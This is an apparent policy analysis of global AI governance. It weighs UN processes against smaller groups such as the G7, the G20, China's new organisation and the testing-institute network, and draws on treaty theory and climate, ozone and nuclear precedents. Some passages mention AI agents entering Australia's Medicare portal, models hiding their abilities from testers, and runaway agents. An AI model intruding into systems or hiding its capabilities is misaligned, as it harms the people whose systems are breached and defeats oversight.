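China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The signatories make up about 15% of the UN's membership and do not include the United States.

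Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, which is much closer to capacity-building than to any of the five functions. At the accompanying conference, a Chinese government commission published an action plan with eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and "security governance". Security governance could cover dangerous models, but it could equally cover data protection or the control of online content. Neither the stated purpose nor the list of areas gives the organisation the task of testing models, exchanging incident reports or agreeing on limits.

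The organisation's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance", while China officially says the UN should be the main channel. These positions are compatible if the Shanghai body delivers projects while the UN discusses principles, and many developing countries might welcome that division. But China would have more influence over an organisation it proposed and hosts than over a UN body with 193 members. The charter's rules on voting, funding and cooperation with the UN will be better evidence than speeches of whether the new body supports the UN's efforts or competes with them.

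China has also started work on testing outside the institutes' network. At a summit of the International Telecommunication Union in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited organisations worldwide to pool their test tools and resources for large AI models. If developing countries join that initiative while richer ones stay with the network, the world could end up with two sets of test methods whose results would be hard to compare.

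### The G7, the G20 and the Singapore Consensus

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and incident sharing. Incident sharing was a timely topic, because OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal the day after the summit ended. But Australia is not a G7 member and was not one of the five partner countries that France involved.

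The leaders' most concrete AI commitments concerned children, as did those at the UN Dialogue three weeks later. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, although the G7 had updated its reporting framework in May. Companies use the framework to report how they follow the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI. The framework is the closest thing the G7 has to commitments that can be checked, but outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them.

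The G20 is more promising for agreed limits because it includes both the United States and China. Its innovation ministers adopted a consensus statement on 2 September, under the American presidency. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner that favours the American approach lists the statement's contents as pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains. Only standards have an obvious link to frontier risk. The ministers met less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so this emphasis was probably deliberate.

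Scientists and companies have gone further than these governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) grew out of a meeting that the Singaporean government organised in May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the American institute.

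They argue that rivals can share much safety research with little or no harm to their competitive position. For instance, a company can tell others how to detect a model hiding its abilities without helping them build a stronger one. After a year in which incidents increased, they also reorganised their priorities and added society's resilience to misuse and failures as a fourth research area, beside risk assessment, safe development and control. They did this partly because models with freely downloadable weights are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards.

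Several of the research priorities closely match the five functions. The Singapore Consensus calls for studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, combined with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, which the Seoul plan for common thresholds needed. It also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. But it is a research agenda and "not a policy document", and its contributors speak only for themselves, so it creates no commitments between Huawei and OpenAI. It does show that American and Chinese experts can agree on research questions, including some that their governments have avoided.

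### Is the UN track taking resources from these groups?

Competition would be most direct where two bodies try to do the same job. For frontier risk, the overlap is small.

| Function | Smaller groups | UN track |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Singapore Consensus, on research priorities | Panel's reports and briefs |
| Agreed limits | None | Possible subject in 2027 |
| Joint testing | Network of institutes | None |
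| Incident notification | US–China channel, with no public rules yet | None |
| Checkable commitments | G7 company reports, voluntary | None |

The UN track could still take people, money and attention that the smaller groups need. Direct evidence would require staffing and spending figures from ministries and institutes before and after August 2025. Without those figures, any judgement rests on weaker evidence about who took part in which efforts, and on the reasons governments gave.

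Yoshua Bengio is the clearest example of competing demands on one person. Besides his work on the Panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, he sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, whose May meeting took place while the Panel was writing its first report. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the safety session in Geneva, also contributed to the Singapore text. Such people have less time for each job, but they also share knowledge between groups that might otherwise repeat each other's work. Competing demands are less of a concern for the institutes' technical staff, since none of the Panel's rapporteurs came from a testing body.

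The Panel's report does not include the amounts its donors gave, so the Panel's funding cannot be compared with that of the smaller groups. The donors' behaviour gives only a hint. Japan supported the Panel and stayed in the network, but the two joint exercises it helped lead took place before the Panel existed, so they cannot show whether Japan funded either the Panel or the network at the expense of the other.

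Governments can find money for AI cooperation when it serves their economic interests. Tanner and colleagues report that the US State Department plans three agreements under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Each agreement would be worth between $1 million and $50 million, for a total of $3 million to $150 million. The money comes from an existing technology security fund, not from AI safety work or the UN.

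Between mid-June and late July 2026, ministers could attend the G7, Pax Silica, the UN Dialogue, the telecommunication union's summit, China's conference in Shanghai and a meeting of Asia-Pacific digital ministers. Small countries could not prepare properly for all of them. The UN track took up two days, and most of the crowding came from the other forums. States could also take part in both the UN track and smaller groups. Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations on the UN resolution, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, both joined Pax Silica in June.

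The United States sends more senior officials to the forum it prefers. Its Treasury Secretary leads the talks with China, while it sent a senior adviser to the UN Dialogue. The UN track is therefore probably not drawing American attention away from smaller groups.

The argument for dilution is stronger when applied to companies' attention, although it then concerns another part of the UN. In July the telecommunication union, Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a worthy aim, but work on internet access leaves Clark less time for issues such as incident reporting. Anthropic and Microsoft have still worked on frontier risk elsewhere. Employees of both companies contributed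 to the Singapore Consensus, and Microsoft signed its testing agreement with the American institute in May.

Governments might also use the UN as an excuse to do less in smaller groups. Britain said it refocused the network because of long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not mention the UN. The United States could hardly use the UN as an excuse, since it opposes the UN's role. VOA reports that Trump again rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit.

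China had the best opportunity to use the UN in this way. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that in September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with Washington meant a shift towards the American model of governance. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the "main channel" but said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. China could later cite the UN's role to refuse limits that Washington proposes, but so far it has used the phrase to defend working both through the UN and directly with the United States.

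## Universal membership against small groups: arguments and precedents

The US–China incident channel has two members, the network of testing institutes has ten and the UN has 193. The best size for coordinating on frontier risk depends partly on the task. A few skilled people with the right access can test a dangerous model for everyone, but a warning about a runaway agent may have to reach every country with a computer network. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how many states an agreement should include, mostly with pollution and trade in mind. Governments have also tried groups of different sizes for climate science, ozone protection and nuclear energy.

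### The case for a seat for everyone

Supporters of a UN role usually argue first from legitimacy. Oweke compares AI with two older disputes. Many countries are pursuing a UN convention on tax because they think the OECD's plan allocates taxing rights unfairly, and indebted countries are setting up a platform to counter a debt system largely run by creditors. In both cases governments are trying to correct existing arrangements, which is slow and painful. With AI, they would like to take part before the rules are settled.

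The NYU Center on International Cooperation says the UN's comparative advantage is the legitimacy that comes from inclusion, but concedes that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. Legitimacy can also help with enforcement. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model works only if courts, police and cloud companies in many countries enforce it, and a government that helped write the ban has less reason to dismiss it as protection for American or Chinese firms.

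Another reason for universal membership is that AI can cause harm across borders. OpenAI's agents entered a health portal in Australia, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the US–China channel. The same could happen to any country with online hospitals, and most such countries belong to none of the smaller groups that deal with frontier risk. When the Panel's report came out, Guterres made a broader version of this point, saying that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have in the result (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

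The third argument concerns countries that may build powerful models later. Oweke counts more than eighty countries working on AI strategies or laws, and sees governments in Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta competing to influence the rules in their regions. A country without a frontier developer gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit today. If it waits until a national company has spent billions on a model, that company will lobby against the limit, and the government may see the model as a matter of national pride.

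But a country that gives up nothing by making a promise can also easily abandon it once keeping it requires a sacrifice. For later entrants to still keep in 2035 a promise they made in 2027, the agreement would have to give them a reason to stay, such as access to chips or markets.

### The case for fewer seats

The main objection to the UN process is that a text needing everyone's consent can only be as strong as the least willing government allows, and the least willing of 193 governments will probably agree to less than the least willing of ten. Even people who support the process accept this objection. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published after the first Dialogue, describes the difficulty of getting all countries beyond "the lowest common denominator".

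Consensus is also slow: the four-page UN resolution took eight months to negotiate. The General Assembly can save time by voting, as it did on the Panel's members. But a majority cannot bind the governments it outvotes, and those governments may include the one whose consent matters most on frontier models.

The third objection is about the agenda. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, citing the International Telecommunication Union, reports that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Their ministers have good reason to ask for computing power before they ask for limits on models they do not build. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the first Dialogue. This agenda may not serve these countries well either. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches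 It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN is reinforcing the concentration of AI that its own scientists warn about.

Supporters of universal membership can fairly reply that the lowest common denominator depends more on which countries take part than on how many. If the United States refuses any limit on its companies, an agreement between two countries will be as empty as one among 193. The smaller groups have not agreed on limits so far either.

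The agenda objection also looks weaker if capacity-building is part of a bargain. Countries that want computing power and training could promise something in return, such as keeping banned models off local servers or prosecuting people who misuse them. A group that includes only developers' governments cannot make that trade. However, negotiators would have to put the assistance and the promises in one text, and the Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting did not link the two.

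Defenders of small groups can reply that people benefit from a good rule even if their government had no part in writing it. Airline passengers in Indonesia and Ethiopia are safer when American regulators certify a Boeing aircraft properly. But relying on another country's regulators is also dangerous. American regulators approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, one after taking off from Jakarta and the other from Addis Ababa, killing 346 people.

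### Does breadth cost depth?

Political scientists call an agreement deep if it makes states do much more than they would have done anyway. The usual view is that adding members makes an agreement shallower. The best-known formal model of this view is in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998).

A simplified version has eleven states around a polluted sea, numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would tolerate the most. They vote on a single pollution limit for all treaty members. Under majority voting, the limit preferred by the middle member wins, so a treaty with all eleven adopts state 6's limit. If only states 1 to 5 join, they adopt state 3's stricter limit. This implies that a treaty should start with a few committed states and admit others as they become more willing.

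Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. Many treaties set different limits for different members. The United States and Japan, for example, had different permitted levels of ozone-destroying chemicals. If limits can differ, a reluctant state can join on lenient terms without loosening anyone else's. Where members need a single policy, as with a common currency, the trade-off returns, and European governments did discuss letting a "hard core" adopt the euro first.

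Gilligan gives an example with five states, each of which wants the others to emit nothing. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty and gets somewhat better terms than the others.

| | Proposer | Three other willing states, each | Reluctant state | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.5 |
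| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.2 |

The reluctant state cuts its emissions by only a third, but this persuades three of the others to cut theirs by 89% instead of 67%, so total emissions fall further than under the smaller treaty.

The example has two limits that matter for AI. The reluctant state would gain more by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that if any invited state refuses, all of them must negotiate again, which he admits is a limitation. His model also covers only the states relevant to the problem, and he notes that even a treaty on the ozone layer could leave out countries whose consumption is negligible. His argument therefore supports inviting a reluctant United States or China to an AI agreement, but it does not show that all 193 states must join.

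A more basic difficulty is that some frontier risks, unlike pollution, can't be reduced country by country. A country that emits a third less helps everyone a little. But if four countries ban the release of a model that can guide a novice through making nerve gas, and a fifth allows it on lenient terms, people everywhere can download it from the fifth. A limit of this kind has to be the same in every country that could release such a model, so including more countries may well mean settling for a weaker limit. Other duties can more easily vary by country. Countries with developers could test models and report failures, while the rest keep a contact point and pass on warnings.

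Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that a simple trade-off between depth and participation is misleading because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. For instance, an AI agreement could state exactly when a government must report an incident but impose no penalties.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, by Thompson and Verdier, compares a single agreement for all states with a set of separate deals. A single agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however hard it is for that state to comply, while tailored deals take a lot of negotiating. Linking every pair of countries would take 45 bilateral channels for ten countries and 18,528 for 193. Washington and Beijing can set up an incident channel for themselves, but nobody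 could build a worldwide warning system from bilateral channels.

Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups have trouble reaching deep first agreements because their members want different things, but they expect the problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. If AI resembles trade in this respect, a first UN text will be shallow, and its value will depend on whether governments build on it.

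### Best efforts and weakest links

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Stopping an asteroid heading for Earth is a best-effort problem, because one country with a good enough rocket can save everyone. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem. Health workers had to stop the virus in every country, since a single remaining outbreak could have spread it again. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, so the success of the worldwide campaign ultimately depended on one of the world's poorest countries.

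Small groups can solve best-effort problems if they have the skill and the money. Weakest-link problems require cooperation from everyone who could spoil the result, even those with little to contribute. The five functions of frontier-risk coordination include both types.

| Function | Closest type | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Best effort in the science | A few dozen experts, and every government that is to rely on the result |
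| Joint testing | Best effort | Institutes with the skill and access to test a model |
| Agreed limits | Weakest link | Every state where someone could train or release a dangerous model |
| Incident notification | Weakest link | Every state where an incident could start, and every state it could reach |
| Checkable commitments | Weakest link | Every state with enough computing power to break the promise |

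A government with no large data centres cannot break a promise about training frontier models, so the poorest country is not always the weakest link. Limits and outside checks depend on how many states could break such a promise, and at present very few could.

### Two states with 90% of the computing power

According to 2025 figures from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover 90% of that computing power. The other 191 UN members have at most 10% between them, an average of about 0.05% each, and somewhat less if any of the clusters are in places outside the UN, such as Taiwan.

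Without the United States, the remaining 192 members would cover at most 25% of this computing power, less than a third of what a two-state agreement would cover. Model production is similarly concentrated. Of the 107 notable models that the Panel lists for 2025, American institutions produced 59 and Chinese institutions 35, or 88% together.

These figures show where known clusters are, which is an imperfect guide to who controls frontier AI. An American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the rest of the world, and a secret military cluster does not count at all. Other countries also control supplies that both powers need. The Panel lists ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces them, among the suppliers with at least 80% of their markets. An agreement that relied on chip supplies would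 need cooperation from the Netherlands and Taiwan. Universal membership would include the Netherlands but not Taiwan, which is not in the UN.

Even so, the numbers strongly favour starting limits on training with a very small group. That advantage will shrink, first because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The Panel notes that the makers of open-weight models cannot monitor their use or intervene when someone misuses them. The Singapore Consensus estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by a year at most.

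The United States and China could agree to restrict such releases, since most leading developers are in those two countries. But once a model is on computers in a hundred countries, protection depends on what the other governments do, for example whether their hospitals fix software flaws and their laboratories check who is ordering dangerous genetic material.

Cheaper training has a similar effect. If, for illustration, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,100 in five years, and companies or ministries in dozens of countries could afford that. The most advanced models might still come from the United States and China, but their existence would not make an older model's ability to help design a pathogen less dangerous. An agreement between those two states would cover new dangers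 well, but its coverage of older ones would weaken every year.

The small group would therefore have to grow before the dangerous abilities spread, starting while most governments still had nothing to give up.

### Climate: the science came first

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Any UN member can join, and nearly all have at some point. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, governments began to negotiate a treaty in February 1991, and they adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992. This is the obvious model for anyone who hopes that the AI Panel's reports will lead to an agreement.

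IPCC authors assess published research and answer comments from other experts and from governments. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until nobody objects. This gives governments a stake in the result, because a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the government's own delegates approved.

Approval also lets governments remove material. In April 2014, delegates in Berlin cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary of a report on reducing emissions, though the material stayed in the full report. Approval does not guarantee that governments will accept the findings later. In October 2018, they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait prevented a UN climate conference from formally welcoming the same report.

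The AI Panel publishes without government approval, so it is much faster and governments cannot dilute its text as a condition of approving it. However, governments can more easily ignore findings they did not approve. Copying the IPCC's procedure would make little sense for frontier models in any case, because the IPCC's sixth assessment took more than seven years, from 2015 to 2023. A summary of frontier AI written over such a period would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

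Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide from a mountain in Hawaii, independently of oil companies, whereas the AI Panel relies heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists climate change among the fields that advanced only after governments combined scattered initiatives in a single agreement. This is true of climate diplomacy, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. Universal agreement on the science made a treaty possible but did not get governments to accept costly limits, and there is little reason to expect AI to be easier.

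### Ozone: a small start and a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for the sequence that the computing figures suggest. Chemicals called CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. It could take effect only once at least eleven parties with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. When it took effect in January 1989, its 29 member states and the European Community together accounted for 82% of consumption, according to Gilligan.

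Trade rules then gave other countries a reason to join. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them. Members also agreed to restrict trade in products containing CFCs. A country outside the protocol that made refrigerators with CFCs risked losing its supplies and its customers, and the risk grew with every new member. Barrett considers these rules central to the protocol's success because they removed much of the benefit of staying out.

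Poorer countries with low consumption also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed on a fund to help them with the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 2009, every UN member had ratified the protocol.

Both sides of the debate over breadth and depth can cite this case. The protocol started with a fairly small number of states and added stricter limits over time, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would recommend. But the founders did not try to keep reluctant countries out, and they gave members different obligations, as in Gilligan's model.

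Advanced chips could play the role in an AI agreement that CFC supplies played in the ozone agreement. A few companies control key steps in making them, so those companies' governments could agree to allow sales only to countries that accept limits on dangerous models. Help with computing power could be the counterpart to the ozone fund and would appeal to the many governments that put capacity-building first.

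Controlling frontier AI differs from controlling CFCs in several ways. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals or chips, but not a copied model. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes and keep making money, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. AI developers have no substitute that would bring in the profits of a frontier model without the abilities that make it dangerous.

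Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect than training a forbidden AI model would be, because instruments in neighbouring countries can pick up CFC emissions but not what a data centre is training. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China with measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan.

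The greatest difference is the political position of the United States. In the 1980s it was among the biggest producers and consumers of CFCs, and it pushed for strong controls. Today it is the largest producer of frontier models and opposes global regulation. Trade restrictions can persuade countries that need a supplier to join an agreement, but they are much less likely to persuade the supplier itself.

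### Nuclear energy: inspection in return for access

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 and now has about 180 member states. Its statute reserves some seats on its 35-member board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which gives them more influence than other members. An AI body could likewise combine wide membership with a smaller group that has the knowledge to act.

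The agency's main inspection powers came later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

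A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declaration with visits, seals, cameras and samples. They try to detect in time if enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms, for plutonium) goes missing. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

The system has had serious failures. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking the sites it had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can choose whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty.

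Trading inspection for access carries over to AI fairly well. Many developing countries want computing power and training, and they might accept checks on large data centres in return. Such a bargain would also deal with later entrants, just as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons before they could build them.

But the treaty put most of the burden on countries without the weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites they select. In AI, the greatest danger at present comes from models in the United States and China, so a treaty on the same terms would require inspections in nearly every country except those two. It would do almost nothing to prevent a developer in California from losing control of a model, though it would be useful against a future developer in a third country.

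AI models are also harder to control physically than plutonium, which is scarce, difficult to make and detectable. A thief can copy a trained model in hours and leave the original in place. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors could count them and record where they go. These records might reveal an undeclared training run, but they would do little to control a model that someone had already stolen or published.

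The nuclear precedent is most encouraging for incident notification. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to inform the countries an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It took effect a month later. A forum with broad membership agreed on a specific duty within five months of the accident, even though the country at fault was a superpower.

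Governments could move so fast partly because the duty required nothing of them unless an accident happened, and because the IAEA already had the staff to receive reports and pass them on. Secrecy was also pointless, since other countries could measure the radiation themselves. But the victim of an intrusion by an AI agent may not recognise it, as Australia found with its health portal, so a government that kept quiet about one would be much less likely to be caught.

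## What the 2027 Dialogue and the Compact review could decide

The next chance to add a duty like nuclear accident notification to the UN process comes in 2027. Governments must first reach common understandings about priorities in AI governance. The General Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact and may renew, change or end the Panel and the Dialogue.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends |
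| May 2027 | Panel's next annual report |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York |
| No fixed date | Consultations on common understandings |
| Between September 2027 and August 2028 | Review of the Compact |
| 11 February 2029 | Terms of the Panel's 40 members end |

The resolution places the review only in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts it in that month, while Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments needed almost eight months for Resolution 79/325. To finish the common understandings after the New York meeting, they would have about four months if the review falls on the earliest of these dates and fifteen if it falls on the latest.

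On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors, Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit at which 27 countries and the EU planned common thresholds for severe risk, and it belongs to the network of testing institutes. It also wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung's September speech to the Assembly focused on the unequal distribution of AI's benefits and announced a global AI hub, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Cha could draw on his country's experience with frontier risk, but his president's speech suggests development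 may come first.

The Co-Chairs choose the main topics of the Dialogue, so they could devote a session to frontier models without asking the Assembly. In Geneva, one session covered both safety and the compatibility of national rules.

### How governments would reach common understandings

The UN General Assembly told the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations" that take into account "the summaries of the previous Dialogues", but set no deadline, procedure or voting rule. Only one Dialogue will have taken place before May 2027, so the plural suggests that the consultations should continue after the New York meeting. Oweke also expects the consultations to draw on the summaries of both meetings. The Geneva summary took two months. If the next one takes as long, it will appear in early July 2027, two months before a September review.

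Co-Chairs Cha and Williams will probably follow the process that governments used for the resolution. They would meet delegations separately and in groups, circulate an outline, and turn it into a draft. Governments would send edits, and the Co-Chairs would revise the text until they thought every government could accept it. They could then put it under a silence procedure, as the facilitators did in July 2025.

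If the consultations fail, the Co-Chairs could still publish a paper under their own names. It would have the same status as the Geneva summary, and a government could dismiss it as the opinion of two ambassadors.

Even a successful text would not bind anyone. It would rank below a General Assembly resolution unless the Assembly endorsed it, and the mandate describes it only as "an input" to the review and to further discussions. The Co-Chairs must seek agreement on priority areas, which could mean little more than a list of topics such as "notification of serious AI incidents". A 24-hour deadline for governments to give notice would go further than the mandate requires, though governments could add one if they all agreed.

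A list can still be useful. UN negotiators prefer wording that governments have already accepted, because objections to it are harder to justify. If the 2027 text names severe risks from frontier models, supporters can quote it in the review and in later resolutions. But if it mentions capacity, children and human rights and leaves out frontier models, opponents could argue that governments had considered the subject and decided it was not a priority.

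The starting positions are far apart. The Center on International Cooperation quotes the first Co-Chairs' finding that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those are nearly all the issues a stronger mandate would have to settle.

### After Guterres

Guterres pressed for work on frontier risk in his last months in office. In his farewell speech in September, he asked the leading AI states to share information on new safety risks and cooperate on testing. *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he also wanted a "multilateral AI risk management framework" with independent oversight. His successor may have other priorities.

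In early December the Security Council had still not chosen a new Secretary-General. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and no veto, to be recommended to the General Assembly. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that in the tenth secret straw poll, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, with one permanent member against. Some diplomats expected a senior UN official to run the organisation as a caretaker from January. A caretaker would probably be reluctant to start anything new on AI while the Co-Chairs were preparing the New York meeting.

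A Secretary-General cannot change either body's mandate or vote in the Assembly. But the Secretary-General decides how much staff time the UN gives the Panel and the Dialogue, speaks publicly for the UN, and would propose the Panel's next 40 members. The United States can veto any candidate for the post, so anyone seeking it in 2026 had a reason not to campaign for UN oversight of AI.

Governments' interest in the subject does not depend on Guterres alone. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. Many of those 128 speeches dealt with access and accountability, so the number is weak evidence of interest in frontier risk.

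### From a shared text to a stronger mandate

Oweke lists four possible outcomes of the review. Governments could renew both bodies, give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on an international legal instrument, or close the UN's work on AI. They could also combine some of these, for instance by renewing the Panel and adding an incident desk.

A stronger mandate would have to get through several stages, and the number of states that could stop it differs at each.

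If the Co-Chairs insist on consensus for the common understandings, any one government can keep a sentence out. This is the easiest place to block a reference to frontier risk, and the objecting government does not have to explain itself in public.

A small minority cannot defeat a text in a General Assembly vote. The UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members present and voting for important questions and a simple majority for others, and abstentions do not count. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the Panel's members and two voted against. Under the two-thirds rule, 57 more states would have had to vote against to defeat them. But governments usually try to adopt such texts by consensus, and supporters may weaken a text to avoid a vote, because the United States would lose it and then ignore the result.

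The Assembly can approve a new function without funding staff for it. Its budget committee prefers consensus, so a few large contributors can bargain posts away. By the end of 2025, members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). The United States paid $725 million in September 2026, which removed the immediate threat to its voting rights in 2027, but it still owed $1.31 billion. The UN is also trying to eliminate hundreds of existing mandates, according to The Korea Times' *What will the next leader of the UN need* (2026). A proposal for a new mandate will therefore go to officials who have just cut others.

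The Assembly could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, but the United States could make a treaty limiting frontier models much less useful by staying out.

The Group of 77 and China can cast about 133 votes, more than the 129 that make up two-thirds of the UN's 193 members. If the group votes together, it can pass a stronger mandate without other countries' support, and no one can pass one over its opposition. Its members rank capacity-building above safety, so supporters of frontier-risk functions would do best to propose them in the same package as capacity-building.

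The timing may undermine that bargain. The proposed UN fund for AI moved to the Assembly's 81st session, which began in September 2026 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). If governments settle the fund before the review opens, developing countries will already have part of what they want, and supporters of incident reporting will have less to offer them.

The resolution has no expiry date, so on the plainest reading, closing the Panel and the Dialogue would also take a decision. The Panel would still need new members after 11 February 2029 and donors before then. Renewal with modest changes looks most likely, because few governments openly oppose the two bodies and their supporters disagree about what to add. At the General Assembly in September, for example, President Lula of Brazil wanted to regulate big technology companies, while President Macron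 of France wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves.

### Proposals for frontier functions

Several of the proposals for 2027 and 2028 would need no new mandate.

| Proposal | Who proposes it | Function | Does Resolution 79/325 allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines for AI | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Agreed limits; checkable commitments if someone enforces them | Governments may discuss them, but neither body can impose them |
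| Panel briefs on safety thresholds and testing methods, perhaps from a standing group | NYU Center on International Cooperation, for the briefs | Shared assessment | Yes, if they stay non-prescriptive |
| International incident notification | Dario Amodei; the Finnish and Norwegian declaration | Incident notification | Governments may agree on a form; a permanent UN desk needs a new decision |
| Link between the Panel and the safety institutes | Rebecca Finlay, at the first Dialogue | Shared assessment, with some help for joint testing | Yes, through informal consultation |
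| Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework | NYU Center on International Cooperation | Joint testing; some groundwork for limits | Only in part |

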